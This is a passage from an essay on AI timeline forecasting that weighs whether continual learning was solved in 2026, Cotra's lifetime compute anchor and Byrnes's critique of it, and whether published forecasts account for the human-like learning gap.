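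Irpan then repeated the exercise. He now took the funding for granted and thought a shortage of data was the most likely reason for scaling to fail, because developers were already trying to train on everything on the internet. His new story relied on models generating text good enough to train other models. By late 2026 this had partly happened. Other models wrote much of the later-stage training data for Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, but models trained with rewards for agreeing with their own answers eventually collapsed. Here too, a forecaster who thought the gap was large could have expected about the same outcome.

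He also considered the objection that models lack physical experience. He doubted this would limit their intelligence, but thought it would probably limit their performance at physical work. Since his definition of AGI includes physical jobs, slow progress in robotics could delay AGI even if the gap in other subjects closed.

### Did anyone solve continual learning in 2026?

Transformer reported that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Amodei had said in August 2025 that some evidence suggested the problem was less difficult than it seemed. As 2026 ends, neither appears to have published a verdict, and the prediction would be hard to judge because it doesn't define "satisfying".

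In the weakest sense, the prediction has partly come true. *Prosaic Continual Learning* expected long inputs, summaries and saved notes to become "quite useful over 2026 and 2027", without any change to a model's weights. Astra succeeded on ARC-AGI-3 with its own reasoning kept in its input, which fits this well. But the best system on Continual Learning Bench achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Models also misjudge which notes matter. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note that Claude ignored, but Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* reports that Claude does the same thing, for instance by connecting a question about fruit flies to the user's job search.

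In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel wants what a model learns at work to go back into its weights, partly because the compression helps people generalise, and he would not accept notes as a solution. He also points out that answering users takes 30 to 50% of an AI company's computing power, and that almost none of this work improves the model.

Several methods do change weights. Low-rank adaptation, a popular one, adds a small set of trainable weights to a model and leaves the rest alone. Transformer compares this to sticking notes in a cookbook, which works for a few changes but won't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. Google's Titans design adds a small memory network that updates itself when it receives surprising input. DonanımHaber's *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi* describes a newer Google method that has the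 model "sleep". The model stops taking input, copies recent information into newly added modules to avoid overwriting old ones, and then practises on text it has generated.

These methods target the right problem but are still research. In August, Pathways AI said continual learning in current systems consists entirely of harnesses and text files. Sutton is more optimistic and told Sequoia Capital that forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. But the published demonstration of that method showed that it keeps a network able to learn, not that it cures forgetting.

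In the strong sense, the prediction looks wrong. As far as the public record shows, no company has released a general model that updates its weights from each day's work and keeps its earlier skills, though a company could have one it hasn't announced. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that the necessary techniques may be closer than most people assume, so AGI could come sooner if they scale and nothing else stands in the way. Irpan replied to arguments of this kind that there are always important ideas nobody has combined yet, so their existence doesn't help predict when somebody will combine them.

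Suppose a strong solution to continual learning had a 30% chance of appearing in 2026 if the gap is small and a 3% chance if it is large. The likelihood ratio for no solution appearing is then 0.70 / 0.97, or 0.72. A forecaster who began the year with a 30% probability of a small gap would now be at 24%, and the forecast for human-level AI by 2030 would fall from 25% to 22%. Some people would change the forecast even less. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert has argued that continual learning is a distraction, because larger systems will acquire something indistinguishable from it "for free". Mowshowitz thinks language models would transform the world without it.

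### The computing power of one lifetime

Every forecast so far has treated the arrival of a human-like learner as a guess. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra included a way to calculate it in a draft report on AI timelines. If an AI system could learn as efficiently as a person, training it might take about as much computing power as a brain uses while growing up. This is her lifetime anchor:

10^15 operations per second × 10^9 seconds (about 30 years) = 10^24 operations

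The estimate for the brain comes from a report by Joe Carlsmith. The calculation would have cost about $10 million at 2019 prices. Cotra then allowed for computers being less efficient than brains. The middle estimate, a factor of 1,000, gives 10^27 operations.

She gave this anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast. It didn't fit what researchers knew about how much data and computing power neural networks need. It also implied that companies could probably have trained such a system already. DeepMind's AlphaStar had used about 10^23 operations, and several companies could have paid for ten or a hundred times as many.

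Her objection has become stronger since then. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. Olmo 3 has 32 billion parameters and trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, so it used about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. That is as much as the lifetime in Cotra's calculation, but Olmo 3 still doesn't learn like a person.

Byrnes, in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, draws a different conclusion from the same fact. He assumes that people learn with an algorithm fundamentally different from deep learning, and that researchers will eventually find and understand it. On that assumption, nobody has trained a lifetime-anchor system because researchers don't have the algorithm yet. The data needs of neural networks would also be irrelevant, since a different algorithm would have its own.

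He thinks the factor of 1,000 should be below 1. Carlsmith's figure is for simulating a brain, and running the brain's method directly should take less computation. A laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, but would take far longer to do it by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Similarly, 30 neurons might produce a regular rhythm that a programmer can write as a single sine function.

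Human-level AI would take time to develop even after the algorithm was found. Deep learning took seven years to get from AlexNet in 2012 to GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes guesses three to six years for a new method, because the chips, money and trained engineers would already be there. AlphaStar's training took 14 days, so a run ten times larger on similar equipment would take 140 days. He concludes that widely used systems could plausibly (with a probability above about 25%) follow in less than ten years, at a training cost of under $10 million.

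This depends heavily on the assumptions, which Byrnes says he doesn't fully believe. If people's efficiency comes from many separate priors, there may be no single algorithm to find. Training could also take much longer if the system had to learn from real-time experience with a robot, though he expects videos, books and virtual worlds to be enough.

The lifetime anchor is still useful to a forecaster who thinks a new algorithm is necessary. It suggests that computing power won't be the obstacle, and that most of the uncertainty is about when somebody will find the algorithm. The forecaster can also use it to check the 60% in the worked example. If human-level AI needs a new algorithm and then at least three years of engineering, somebody would have to find the algorithm by the end of 2027 for human-level AI to arrive by 2030. A forecaster who accepts those assumptions should use a probability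 below 60%, unless AI systems can do much of the engineering faster than people did.

### Do published forecasts include the gap?

The best-known forecasts mostly leave the gap out or include it indirectly. The AI Futures group's model starts from coding time horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam explains that *AI 2027* and the group's updates rely on measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. METR's measurements mostly use tasks that a program can score. Naam argues that this selects neat tasks and overstates what AI can do in ordinary work. He says that from June to October 2026, the length of research task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* had predicted.

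A large gap could explain part of that difference, because real projects require a model to learn more as it goes. Naam's comparison doesn't separate the effect of learning from that of other complications, such as unclear instructions. Forecasters could better estimate the effect of learning by comparing performance on tasks of the same length that do and don't depend on knowledge from earlier weeks, then entering the difference in their forecasting model as a separate number.

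The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asks about AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Learning on the job probably matters a lot for meeting that standard, and the panelists may well have considered it. But the median date combines their views on the gap with their views on everything else, so a reader can't tell how far the date would move if the gap closed.

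Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, has the same limitation, though one of its questions includes sample efficiency on a single game. Its conditions for "weakly general AI" have included learning the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. The combined forecast doesn't show how much that condition affects the date.

Cotra's 5% weight is more explicit than any of these, so a reader who disagrees with it can change it and recalculate. The surveys could be similarly explicit if they also asked for the chance of AGI by a given year, first assuming that a system passes a test of human-like learning by the end of 2029, and then assuming that none does. If the two answers were nearly the same, forecasters could focus less on how far AI is from human-like learning.
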